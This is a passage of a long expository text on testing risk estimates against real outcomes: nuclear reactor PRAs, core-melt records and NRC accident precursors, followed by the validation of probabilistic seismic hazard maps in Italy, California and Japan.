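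The estimates had so far affected few licensing decisions. NRC staff had searched for such decisions in December 1978 and found many mentions of the study but only three uses that they needed to reconsider. Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer who shared the group chairman's surname, sent the results to a licensing appeal board.

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked small losses of coolant made worse by human error high among the risks, and six months before the accident the Lewis group had urged the NRC to take them more seriously. The NRC staff's new procedures for using risk assessment were not due until June.

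According to the later committee's account, given in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990), the presidential commission that investigated the accident pointed out that it was of the type the study had found most probable for a similar reactor, and the NRC reversed its attitude to the method. The accident was good evidence that the study had directed attention to the right weaknesses. It was much weaker evidence for the study's total, since an analyst would hardly expect an accident within a few hundred reactor-years at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

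### Doing the study again

The NRC's next major assessment, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), covered Surry and Peach Bottom again and added three plants, Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion. Its analysts had to estimate many things that nobody had measured, such as the pressure on the containment building if molten fuel burst out of the reactor vessel.

Reviewers of the first draft, published in 1987, criticised the informal way analysts had gathered expert opinion. For the second draft, the NRC's contractors used formal expert elicitation. Panels of specialists studied the evidence, each specialist separately gave a probability distribution, and the analysts averaged the distributions. The analysts then applied Monte Carlo sampling to all the uncertain inputs together, so the result was a full probability distribution.

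The NRC sent the second draft to a new committee in 1989, chaired by Kouts from the Lewis group. Its eight other members included Rasmussen and William Kastenberg, who had led a review of the first draft. Another member, Leo LeSage, chaired a separate review by the American Nuclear Society. Both committees recommended that the NRC publish the final version as soon as possible. Their members knew the subject very well, but the two reviews were not fully independent because LeSage served on both committees and Rasmussen, who had directed the earlier study, served on one.

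The table compares the two studies' estimates of core damage per million reactor-years. Each entry is the median with its 90 percent range. The 1975 ranges apply the team's factor of 5, and the NUREG-1150 figures exclude fires and earthquakes.

| Plant | 1975 study | NUREG-1150 |
|---|---|---|
| Surry | 60 (12 to 300) | 23 (7 to 130) |
| Peach Bottom | 30 (6 to 150) | 1.9 (0.4 to 13) |
| Sequoyah | not studied | 37 (12 to 180) |
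| Grand Gulf | not studied | 1.2 (0.2 to 12) |
| Zion | not studied | 240 (110 to 840) |

The two estimates for Surry agree fairly well. The new median for Peach Bottom is 16 times lower than the old one and lies below the entire 1975 range. Both new medians are lower, as EPRI would have expected. But owners had modified their plants after Three Mile Island, so the analysts may have been measuring safer plants rather than correcting an old mistake.

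Zion's median is 200 times Grand Gulf's, which supports the Lewis group's complaint about applying the results for two reactors to a hundred. Zion's owner had already promised changes to reduce the frequency of the most important accident sequences, and Taylor told the commissioners that the final version should account for those changes.

Despite the criticism of the 1975 bounds, the later, more careful analysis produced slightly narrower ones. At Surry, the top of the new range is about 19 times the bottom, compared with 25 times in 1975. Fifteen more years of equipment records could justify the narrower range. But neither range allows for missing scenarios, so the new one may also leave out much of what concerned the Lewis group.

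For the same reason, agreement between the studies is weak evidence that either is right. Both teams used the same method and overlapping equipment records, and worked for the same agency. If both had overlooked the same kind of flood, their estimates would have agreed just as well. German analysts also got results similar to Rasmussen's, but they had followed his approach closely. A team using different data and a different method, without knowing the earlier answer, would have provided a stronger test.

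### Review as routine

A PRA now normally has to be peer reviewed before it can support a change to an American reactor's licence. Owners began reviewing each other's PRAs systematically in the late 1990s, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first standard for PRAs in 2002. It now issues the standard jointly with the American Nuclear Society, and they published a new edition in 2022. Under NRC guidance from 2004, revised in 2020, if a PRA has had a satisfactory review against an accepted standard, NRC staff can concentrate on the parts that matter most to the request instead of checking the whole model.

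The reviewers cannot have worked on the PRA they are judging. They check whether the analysts searched systematically for initiating events, whether calculations support assumptions such as how many pumps the core needs, and whether the treatment of failure rates, shared causes and human error meets the standard. They also check that an outsider can trace the results, which was nearly impossible in 1975. The owner has to resolve their findings or justify leaving them open, so evading a good criticism is much harder than it was for Rasmussen's team. The PRA needs a new review after a major change of method, but not after a routine update with recent data.

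These reviews compare a model with good practice. Most of the reviewers come from other plants and from the firms that build PRAs, and they use the same industry failure rates and methods. They can readily notice when a plant's analysts have omitted a scenario that everyone else includes, but they would probably miss one that the whole industry has overlooked.

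## Do reactor risk estimates agree with the accidents and near misses on record?

Peer reviewers mostly compare one PRA with others. A rougher but more direct check is to divide the number of core melts by the total years of reactor operation, and the world's reactors have now run long enough for this.

Reactors running in 2026 have accumulated about 13,500 reactor-years, based on the number of reactors of each age in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Age Distribution* table. Roughly 200 closed reactors add some 6,000, for a total near 20,000. Actual operating time is somewhat less because the ages include periods when reactors stood idle, as many in Japan did after 2011.

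Three accidents at commercial power plants have melted much of a reactor's core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the total is three accidents or five reactors. Probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) that leave out earthquakes and floods are more fairly compared with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl alone, because those accidents began inside the plant.

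| What counts | Number | Per million reactor-years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 150 | 31 to 440 |
| Melted reactors | 5 | 250 | 81 to 580 |
| Accidents that began inside the plant | 2 | 100 | 12 to 360 |

The intervals are calculated as if melts were independent, but a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima melts, so the interval in the second row should be wider. A looser definition of a melt would also count partial melts at early reactors, such as the one at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966.

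The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated 50 core melts per million reactor-years, so the recorded rate is three to five times its central figure. Three accidents are too few to refute it. At 50 per million, 20,000 reactor-years would produce one accident on average, with an 8 percent chance of three or more. An estimate of 10 per million for every reactor since the 1950s would fit the record much less well, because the chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 900.

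GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, counts 415 running reactors. That fleet would have an accident about every 16 years at a rate of 150 per million reactor-years, and about every 240 years at 10 per million.

EPRI had used operating experience to argue that the 1975 estimate was at most four times too low. The article *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) gives the data behind this kind of claim. It starts with the records of American commercial reactors, then adds similar reactors worldwide, and then US Navy reactors. Four times the 1975 estimate is 200 per million reactor-years. The later record is below that limit if Fukushima counts as one accident and above it if it counts as three.

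### Is the comparison fair?

One defense of PRAs is that the accidents happened to different designs. Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power as its cooling water boiled away, which Western reactors are designed not to do. Excluding it removes one of the three accidents but only a few hundred reactor-years, so the estimated frequency falls by about a third. But removing the designs that failed improves any record, so the exclusion is convincing only if engineers could have made the same distinction between designs before the 1986 accident.

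Another reply is that owners learned from each accident and changed their plants, so the record of reactors in 1975 is weak evidence about reactors today. Two of the three accidents happened by the end of 1986, in roughly the first fifth of all reactor operation to date. The rate was about 500 accidents per million reactor-years up to then and has been about 60 since. However, if the frequency had never changed, there would still have been about a 10 percent chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in that first fifth.

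Statisticians have tried to answer this question by analysing many smaller accidents along with the meltdowns. In a 2017 study, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette estimated the costs of about 175 nuclear events. They found that events costing more than $20 million had become less frequent since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl, and now happened about 3 times per 1,000 reactor-years. But the largest events had not become less costly, so a falling rate of small accidents is weak evidence about large ones. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the other events combined, and the researchers estimated a 50 percent chance of another event at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

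In 2014, Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque instead used a model that gives recent years more weight than distant ones. Fukushima raised their estimate of the risk of a meltdown in the following year tenfold. Estimates from such a model fall quickly during years without accidents and rise sharply after one, and it is hard to say whether the estimate before Fukushima was too low or the one after it was too high.

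A plant owner can also object, with good reason, that the world average does not describe their plant. The median estimates for the five plants in NUREG-1150 average 61 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, and Zion alone accounts for about four fifths of that average. If plants differ that much, a few high-risk plants cause most of the accidents, and a meltdown at one of them does not contradict a low estimate for a safer plant. The accident record can therefore test only the average of all the estimates.

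But some of the differences between plants' risk estimates come from the analysts. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a critique from the Union of Concerned Scientists (Lochbaum, 2000), compares the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas with its twin, Callaway in Missouri. According to the owners' assessments, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. The first calculation for Watts Bar in Tennessee gave an accident frequency 13 times that of the similar Sequoyah plant, and a recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of 2. An owner who relies on a low plant-specific figure needs to show that other analysts would get a similar one.

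The last reply is that many PRAs were never meant to cover accidents like Fukushima. The NUREG-1150 medians exclude earthquakes and fires, and their average of 61 per million is well within the interval for accidents that began inside the plant. This supports the calculation, but the result still shouldn't be used as a plant's total risk, because people living nearby are also exposed to the accidents that the analysts left out.

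### How the NRC scores a near miss

In 1978 the Lewis group recommended that the NRC apply the methods of the 1975 study to partial accidents as they occurred. The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island. A precursor is a real event in which some, but not all, of the steps to a catastrophe occurred.

The record of near misses comes from reports that plant owners must file when safety equipment fails or a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), Idaho National Laboratory screens 100 to 200 reports a year for signs of danger, such as a loss of off-site power or the failure of an emergency cooling system, and drops about 85 percent of them. An NRC analyst then reviews the rest and can often dismiss an event with a simple calculation that deliberately overstates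 the risk.

For the remaining events, the analyst adjusts the NRC's risk model of the plant to match what happened. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1, and the model calculates the chance that the other defences would also have failed. The analyst considers whether the crew could have repaired something or used other equipment. A second analyst and a manager check the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

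The example plant from the earlier discussion of PRAs loses its normal water supply once in ten years and has two emergency pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If the water supply fails and pump A does not start, core damage depends only on whether pump B fails, apart from some much less likely failures. The event's score, called the conditional core damage probability, is therefore about 1 in 100.

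Suppose instead that a test finds pump A has been broken for 30 days, during which the water supply never failed. The score is then the extra probability of core damage over those 30 days, about 8 in 100,000.

An event normally counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000, and reports significant precursors to Congress.

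### The hole at Davis-Besse

The most recent significant precursor was discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in early 2002. Cooling water had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure.

The lining did not break, so analysts had to work out how much the damage had raised the risk. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole. Emergency pumps would have replaced it from a tank and, once that ran low, with spilled water drawn from a sump at the bottom of the containment building. But debris could have clogged the screen over the sump, and recirculating the water might have damaged the high-pressure pumps. Inspectors discovered these faults on different dates, but the NRC analysed them together because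 a plant with a hole in its lid would have needed all of this equipment at once.

The estimated increase in the probability of core damage was 6 in 1,000, as much risk as the average reactor in the 1975 study would accumulate in 120 years. This estimate is roughly the chance that the lining would burst multiplied by the chance that cooling would then fail. Chances of 10 percent and 6 percent would produce it, but so would 2 percent and 30 percent. Routine equipment records do not provide either number, because reactors do not normally operate with a hole in the lid.

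Davis-Besse was informative even without the score. Eighteen months earlier, Lochbaum had criticised PRAs for assuming that reactor vessels cannot fail and that ageing does no damage. Davis-Besse showed one way a vessel could fail, though it did not prove that one would. It was not an isolated case, since the NRC's list of precursors for fiscal 2002 had five other entries related to cracking around control rod nozzles.

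### The first precursor study

Contractors for the NRC published the first precursor study in 1982. They searched about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, selected 529 for detailed review, and found 169 precursors. They combined the scores to estimate that American reactors should have had 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years in that period, which is 34 to 90 times the estimate in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

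The comparison caused an uproar. Science Applications, a contractor that had done much of the analysis, asked a separate group of its own staff to review the study. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) defended the ranking of events but thought that comparing the total with PRA estimates had "no real meaning". The study averaged very different plants, used simple models and gave no uncertainty ranges. It also described past faults, many of which owners had since fixed.

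Basin and colleagues also noted that much of the total came from Three Mile Island, which the study counted as a precursor with a probability of 1. One accident in 432 reactor-years gives a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years before any near misses are added. But a single accident is consistent with a wide range of frequencies, from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 78 reactor-years. The near misses narrow that range only to the extent that the probabilities assigned to them can be trusted.

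The scores were the weakest part of the 1982 study. INPO, the industry body that collects equipment failure reports, rescored the study's most serious events and got lower figures for nearly all of them. For the Browns Ferry fire of 1975, the study's figure was 39 percent and INPO's was below 0.4 percent, although both used similar event trees. The study assumed that the plant had certainly lost its high-pressure cooling, while INPO gave that a 5 percent probability and was also more optimistic about two other systems. Basin and colleagues attributed much of the gap to systematic bias between the two groups.

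### Have near misses become rarer?

The estimated risk fell sharply after Three Mile Island. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, gives the estimate from the 1980–81 precursors as 0.16 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the figure for 1969–79. Plants had improved, but 1980–81 was also a short period with no accident.

The NRC's list of significant precursors contains 57 events up to 2024, excluding Three Mile Island. Forty-one date from before 1980, 12 from the 1980s, 3 from the 1990s, and one, Davis-Besse, from the years since. The rate fell from about one per 11 reactor-years before 1980 to about one per 2,400 since 2000.

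Changes in scoring can hardly explain a drop that large, but they make its size less certain. Analysts used simplified calculations until 1992, which may have exaggerated the severity of some early events. But the early screening ignored failures that left a backup working, so the NRC thinks it undercounted precursors in the 1970s and 1980s. Sattison thought the changes were too extensive for the program's reports to show overall risk trends. The NRC does see a significant improvement in safety, although it advises against relying on precursors alone.

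The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports, 24 of which needed analysis, and identifies 10 precursors. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the lowest ten-year total in the program's history, but their overall rate shows no significant trend. Emergency diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, which ties the record.

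The NRC takes the absence of an upward trend in precursors as evidence that owners are managing risk effectively. The number of precursors is a poor measure of total risk, though, because two of the decade's 74, both losses of off-site power, accounted for about 65 percent of it. Each had an estimated chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of leading to core damage. Over about 950 reactor-years, the 74 precursors together imply between 0.3 and 3 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. One more event like Davis-Besse would have at least doubled that rate and perhaps raised it twentyfold.

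### Scoring the evidence with the model under test

An implied frequency of 3 per million or less supports low PRA estimates much less than it appears to, because the scores themselves come from PRA models. If those models underestimate the chance that the remaining defences fail, the scores also underestimate how close each event came to disaster.

In the example plant, the score after the water supply and pump A have both failed is 1 in 100 if the pumps fail independently. If a tenth of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, pump B is more likely to have failed too, and the same event scores 11 in 100. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence in the PRA would make the same mistake in the score, so the two results would agree even though both were wrong.

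Omissions in the plant models carry over in the same way. The Browns Ferry fire has the highest score on the NRC's list, 40 percent, yet in 2024 most of the agency's plant models did not include fires or floods inside the plant. Analysts judge those risks separately, often without calculating a number. The NRC added earthquakes to all its models only in 2017 and high winds in 2020.

Events that do not fit a risk model are some of the most useful for checking it. The precursor reports for 1990 to 1992 each listed about 50 potentially significant events that analysts did not score, either because scoring was impractical or because they lacked the information. Sattison argues that if analysts cannot place a noteworthy event in a risk model, the model may be inadequate.

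The problem is also less serious the closer an event came to catastrophe. When an event scores 40 percent, the model supplies only the last step and the true probability can be at most two and a half times the score, whereas nearly all of a 1 in a million score comes from the model. Someone who distrusts PRAs should therefore give most weight to the worst near misses and very little to the sum of the small ones.

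Analysts can also use precursors without scoring them, by counting partial accidents and comparing the total with the number a PRA predicts. The example plant should lose its water supply and one of its two pumps about once in 500 years, so 100 such plants should have about four of these events in 20 years. Fifteen would be strong evidence against the model, regardless of how likely the final step of the accident was thought to be.

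The 1982 study made a test of this sort by estimating from event reports how often the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies backup water to the steam generators, failed completely when needed. The reports included a 1974 test at Turkey Point in Florida in which all three pumps failed to start, two because workers had overtightened their seals. The study estimated 11 failures per 10,000 demands, 30 times the 1975 figure and almost four times the top of that figure's uncertainty range. INPO, counting the same history more leniently, got about 2 per 10,000, which is within the range but six times the 1975 figure. The two groups disagreed about which events were complete failures, but both found the system less reliable than Rasmussen's team had calculated.

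## How are earthquake hazard maps tested against short records?

A reactor risk model that includes earthquakes needs an estimate of how often strong shaking will hit the plant. Seismologists calculate this frequency with probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), a method that the engineer Allin Cornell published in 1968. As with a fault tree, the analyst uses quantities that are easier to estimate to calculate a frequency too low to observe. Repeating the calculation at thousands of sites produces a hazard map.

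### Adding up the earthquakes

A PSHA starts with a list of the earthquakes that could shake the site and the annual frequency of each. Seismologists estimate these from catalogues of past earthquakes, from how fast faults slip, and from the Gutenberg–Richter relation, by which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A ground-motion model, which is an equation, then gives the typical shaking from an earthquake of a given magnitude at a given distance. Seismologists fit it to recordings, and sometimes to simulations where recordings are scarce. Recordings scatter widely around the typical value, so the equation also describes the scatter.

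The annual frequency of shaking stronger than some level a is then

λ(a) = ν₁ P(A > a | m₁, r₁) + ν₂ P(A > a | m₂, r₂) + …

Here ν₁ is the annual frequency of the first earthquake on the list, m₁ is its magnitude, r₁ is its distance from the site, and A is the shaking at the site. The analyst multiplies each earthquake's frequency by the chance that it would shake the site harder than a, then adds the results.

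The table shows this calculation for a site with three kinds of earthquake and a shaking level of 0.3 g (30 percent of the acceleration of gravity). The calculation assumes that about two thirds of recordings fall within a factor of 1.75 of the typical value.

| Earthquake | Frequency | Typical shaking at the site | Chance of exceeding 0.3 g | Exceedances per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 6, nearby | 1 in 50 years | 0.12 g | 5% | 0.0010 |
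| Magnitude 7, nearby | 1 in 500 years | 0.30 g | 50% | 0.0010 |
| Magnitude 8, distant | 1 in 200 years | 0.09 g | 2% | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | | 0.0021 |

The total corresponds to a return period of about 475 years, a level engineers often describe as having a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. By the formula for quiet records, the chance of at least one exceedance in t years is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the return period. Setting this to 0.1 for t = 50 gives T ≈ 50/0.105, or about 475 years.

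Nearly half of the hazard in the example comes from magnitude 6 earthquakes, which usually produce only 0.12 g at the site. They contribute this much because they are common and because one in twenty shakes the site far more than usual.

Experts often disagree about the inputs. If some think the magnitude 7 earthquake happens every 200 years instead of every 500, an analyst can include both views in a logic tree, a set of alternative assumptions weighted by credibility. The exceedance frequency is 0.0021 a year with the 500-year estimate and 0.0036 with the 200-year estimate. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, the average is 0.0027, which shortens the return period to 370 years. The scatter in the ground-motion model is aleatory uncertainty, while the weights express epistemic uncertainty and come largely from judgement. Real trees are much bigger, and a recent Italian one has about 600 branches,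 which makes its result hard for outsiders to reproduce.

### One site and a hundred sites

A short record without events provides little evidence about whether a hazard map is correct. The chance that shaking at one site stays below the map's 475-year level for 50 years is 90 percent if that level is correct and 99 percent if its true return period is 4,750 years.

A hundred independent sites provide a much better test. If the map is correct, about 10 of them should exceed the 475-year level in 50 years, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. If the true return period is 200 years, about 22 sites will exceed it, which is four standard deviations too many. A true return period of 950 years would be harder to detect, because about 5 sites would exceed the level, and that could easily happen with a correct map.

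But a large earthquake shakes many sites at once. Suppose the 100 sites form ten groups of ten, and all the sites in a group exceed the level together or not at all. The expected number is still 10, but the standard deviation rises to 9.5, so 22 exceedances would no longer be surprising. If all 100 sites form one group, either none or all of them exceed the level.

Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, measured this effect in an imaginary region whose hazard map was correct by construction. They simulated 10,000 shaking histories and counted the sites where shaking exceeded the 500-year level. After 50 years, the average was 10 percent of sites, as expected. But in a region with as few earthquakes as north-west Europe, the share in individual histories ranged from almost none to 90 percent.

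Vanneste and colleagues then worked out how large an error in a map could go undetected in 50 years of data. In the quiet region, a map could understate the shaking by 93 percent or overstate it by more than 200 percent without failing the test. In a region as active as California, errors between about −20 and +30 percent would go unnoticed, and even this range was optimistic because the simulation left out earthquakes above magnitude 7.1. They concluded that the arithmetic of PSHA works, which verifies the method. Validation is harder because there is only one real earthquake history to compare with a map.

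### Fifty years of Italian recordings

Italy has debated for years whether to replace its official hazard map, which is about twenty years old. Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023), in *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*, tested that map, its proposed replacement and a European one against real recordings. At L'Aquila, in a high-hazard part of the country, two of the maps can differ by more than 35 percent.

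The researchers used the 143 stations that had operated longest between 1973 and 2019, most of them for 40 to 45 years. For each map they simulated 500,000 histories of Italian earthquakes, in which each earthquake shook all the stations. They ignored shaking at stations that were not yet installed or had closed, and discarded another 9 percent of the simulated recordings because real stations miss some earthquakes. This gave the range of exceedance counts that a correct map would produce 95 percent of the time. The table compares these ranges, in brackets, with the actual counts for peak ground acceleration.

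| Return period | Official map | Proposed Italian map | European map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 46 (76–140) | 55 (75–165) | 48 (76–163) |
| 475 years | 8 (4–19) | 4 (4–22) | 4 (5–21) |
| 975 years | 4 (1–11) | 1 (1–12) | 0 (1–11) |
| 2,475 years | 2 (0–5) | 0 (0–6) | 0 (0–5) |

Iervolino and colleagues repeated the tests for two measures of how strongly buildings would respond. The maps failed 10 of the 36 tests, always because there were too few exceedances. Eight of the failures were at the 50-year level.

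The maps did better at the long return periods that engineers care about, but the test is weakest there. At 2,475 years the acceptable range always includes zero, so no map could have failed for predicting too much shaking. Iervolino and colleagues suggest that the failures at 50 years may come from missing records or from the way seismologists remove aftershocks from earthquake catalogues. Those problems might not affect the rarer levels. Still, the maps nearly always failed the 50-year test, which was the most demanding.

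The results also did little to settle the Italian argument, because in nine of the twelve combinations of return period and shaking measure, either all three maps passed or all three failed.

### A thousand years of damage reports

Seismometers have been in use only since the late nineteenth century, but people have described earthquake damage for much longer. Seismologists turn these descriptions into intensities, which are grades on a scale of effects on people and buildings. To compare a hazard map with them, researchers convert the map's accelerations into intensities and count the sites where the strongest historical shaking exceeded the mapped value. They then compare the share of such sites with 1 − e^(−t/T), the share expected if the map is correct, where t is the length of the record and T is the map's return period.

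Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, collected comparisons from California and four countries. The California data contain 46,502 reports from 62 earthquakes, according to the earthquake news site Temblor.

| Region | Length of record | Map's return period | Expected share of sites above the map | Actual share |
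|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 years | 475 years | 29% | 6% |
| Nepal | 379 years | 475 years | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 years | 475 years | 66% | 34% |
| Japan | 510 years | 475 years | 66% | 27% |
| Italy | 1,008 years | 2,500 years | 33% | 3% |

If the maps were sound, the observed shaking in each comparison would be about equally likely to fall above or below the prediction. Five independent comparisons would all find less shaking than predicted only about 1 time in 32. However, the five were not fully independent, since all the researchers had to convert accelerations into intensities and used similar equations. *A new probabilistic shift away from seismic hazard reality in Italy?* (2014), an earlier comparison of eight maps, also found a tendency to overestimate all but the most destructive shaking. Three of the eight maps came from a rival method that does not use PSHA.

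Salditch and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch mainly in the California data. Allowing for soft ground, which amplifies shaking, tended to increase the mismatch by up to 10 percent. Historical records miss many smaller earthquakes that the hazard model includes, and correcting for this reduced the mismatch by 10 to 15 percent. Using the median of the logic tree instead of the average, which a few high branches can pull upwards, reduced it by about 10 percent.

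The conversion equations mattered most. They work well for typical shaking but overstate the intensity of unusually strong shaking, which contributes most of the hazard on these maps. In the example above, a magnitude 6 earthquake that happened to produce 0.3 g would probably do less damage than a magnitude 7 earthquake with the same peak, because its shaking would end sooner. An equation that converts both peaks to the same intensity would exaggerate the damage from the smaller earthquake.

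Correcting the equations reduced the California mismatch by 40 to 70 percent. Shaking should have exceeded the mapped level at 29 percent of sites but did so at only 6 percent, and the correction is equivalent to raising that 6 percent to between 15 and 22 percent. Salditch and colleagues expect the correction to work in other countries too, because those countries' conversion equations come from the same standard method, but so far they have measured its effect only in California.

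They found no evidence of a systematic fault in probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA). This is reassuring about the maps, but it also shows how easily an error in the comparison can look like an error in the model. An error in the comparison could also hide one in the model. If a map had understated the shaking and the equations used in the comparison had exaggerated it by the same amount, the map would have appeared correct.

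### Forecasts written down in advance

People who build a hazard map already know the earthquake history used to test it, and that knowledge may have influenced the map. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of scientists, avoids this problem by testing forecasts only against earthquakes that happen after the forecasts are made. Modellers submit computer code, and a testing centre runs it automatically. According to *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, the centre first checked that each program gave the same forecasts there as on the modeller's computer, then ran it for weeks or months to see whether it was stable.

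*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results. Between August 2007 and August 2018, 27 models issued 51,625 forecasts of the next day's earthquakes in California. The main analysis tests 21 of the models against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more.

Twenty of the 21 models forecast the total number of earthquakes acceptably. The best of them forecast about 254 over eight years, and 246 happened. Fifteen models got the locations right, and at least 20 got the distribution of magnitudes right. These results are strong because nobody could adjust the models after seeing the data.

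The result for the number of earthquakes depends on how much variation the test allows, though. Earthquakes cluster because one sets off others, but an older version of the test assumes that they arrive independently, and only 2 of the 21 models passed it. To account for clustering, Bayona and colleagues also used a distribution with a wider spread, which is more realistic but makes the test easier to pass.

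The models did worst on the most important days. All available forecasts were too low on the days of three large earthquakes, including the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake in 2010, and at the start of a swarm in 2012. These models give a large earthquake a low probability on any particular day unless many smaller ones are already happening.

Large earthquakes were also too rare to test the models' estimates of how often they happen. There were 597 earthquakes above magnitude 3.95, which by the Gutenberg–Richter relation implies about 0.6 above magnitude 6.95, and one occurred. Even for magnitude 4.95 and above, some comparisons between models used only 6 or 7 earthquakes, according to a supplement by Bayona and colleagues. Most scoring methods also give every earthquake about the same weight, according to *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025), a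 report to SCEC, a California earthquake research centre. A model can therefore earn a high score from small earthquakes that cause no damage.

CSEP has still shown why it is useful to test models on earthquakes that happen after the forecasts are made. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake* describes models that combine several forecasts and had looked better than a simple benchmark on past data. The benchmark smooths the locations of past small earthquakes into a map of where future ones are likely. When the researchers tested the combined models on new earthquakes in California, none was significantly more informative than the benchmark.

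These experiments test only the part of a PSHA that describes where and how often earthquakes happen, not the ground-motion model. The 2026 results cover the next day, not the next 50 years. *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20* (2024) compares the European hazard and risk models with damage from that earthquake, and argues that a complete model still needs testing after its components have passed their own tests.

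### Can an earthquake prove a hazard map wrong?

The magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 made the testing of hazard maps a matter of public argument. Within two years of the Japanese government's 2010 map, the earthquake caused shaking at grade "6-lower" on the Japanese intensity scale in an area where the map had put the chance of such shaking at less than 0.1 percent in 30 years. That probability means a return period of more than 30,000 years.

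*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) traced the underestimate of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake to assumptions that supported each other. The mapmakers divided the offshore plate boundary into segments and assumed that these would not break together, but five did. Short records showed no giant earthquake there, which fitted a theory that only young, fast-moving plates could produce one. There was already evidence against this theory. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake was much larger than the theory allowed, geologists had found traces of a huge tsunami that struck the Tohoku coast in 869, and satellite measurements showed strain building up.

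Stein and colleagues argued that Tohoku was part of a pattern. The earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008 and in Haiti in 2010 struck areas that maps had marked as low-hazard, and shaking in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011 was stronger than the map had predicted for the next 10,000 years. They thought there were too many such cases to explain as bad luck, though any one of them could be. They admitted that looking only at places where large earthquakes had happened biased the comparison against the maps. Geller had gone further in 2011 and recommended discarding the Japanese map and the methods behind it.

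In a 2012 reply to an earlier version of the criticism, Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda asked whether recent earthquakes had exposed flaws in PSHA or misunderstandings of it. The argument over central Italy shows such a misunderstanding. In *NDSHA* (2017), advocates of a rival method note that shaking above 0.35 g in 2009 and 0.4 g in 2016 exceeded the 475-year map values of 0.25 to 0.275 g. But a 475-year level is not a maximum, and Iervolino and colleagues explain that exceedances are expected under PSHA near the epicentre of any moderately large earthquake. Judging the map also requires counting all the sites where shaking did not exceed the map value.

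Tohoku is harder to dismiss. If the map was right, the chance of such shaking at a given site within two years was at most 1 in 15,000. Suppose an analyst had put a 10 percent chance on a true return period of 1,000 years and a 90 percent chance on 30,000. The earthquake was 30 times as likely under the shorter period, so she should now be about 77 percent confident in the shorter one. That figure is somewhat too high, because critics chose Tohoku after the earthquake from many places where a surprise could have happened. The old tsunami deposits do not have this problem, so they are better evidence against the map.

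PSHA may be sound even if the Tohoku map was wrong. The formula only adds up the earthquakes the analyst supplies, so a defender can always blame the inputs. This makes the method almost impossible to refute with an earthquake, although an earthquake can still count against a particular map.

Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for ontological errors in probabilistic forecasting models of natural systems*, define an "ontological error" as one in which a model misrepresents both the world and the uncertainty about it, so the truth lies outside everything the model allows. To test fairly for such an error, testers need an "experimental concept", a decision made outside the model about which observations can be grouped and counted as a frequency. The Italian test used one when it pooled exceedances at 143 stations.

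In the earlier logic tree example, one branch implies that 10 percent of sites should exceed 0.3 g in 50 years, and the other implies 16 percent. If 13 of 100 independent sites exceed it, the result fits both branches. If 30 do, neither branch is credible, and the model has an ontological error that changing the weights would not fix.

Marzocchi and Jordan also prefer to test a model's original predictions before updating it with the new data, because this gives the model more chances to fail. They reject the view that models of rare natural events cannot be validated.

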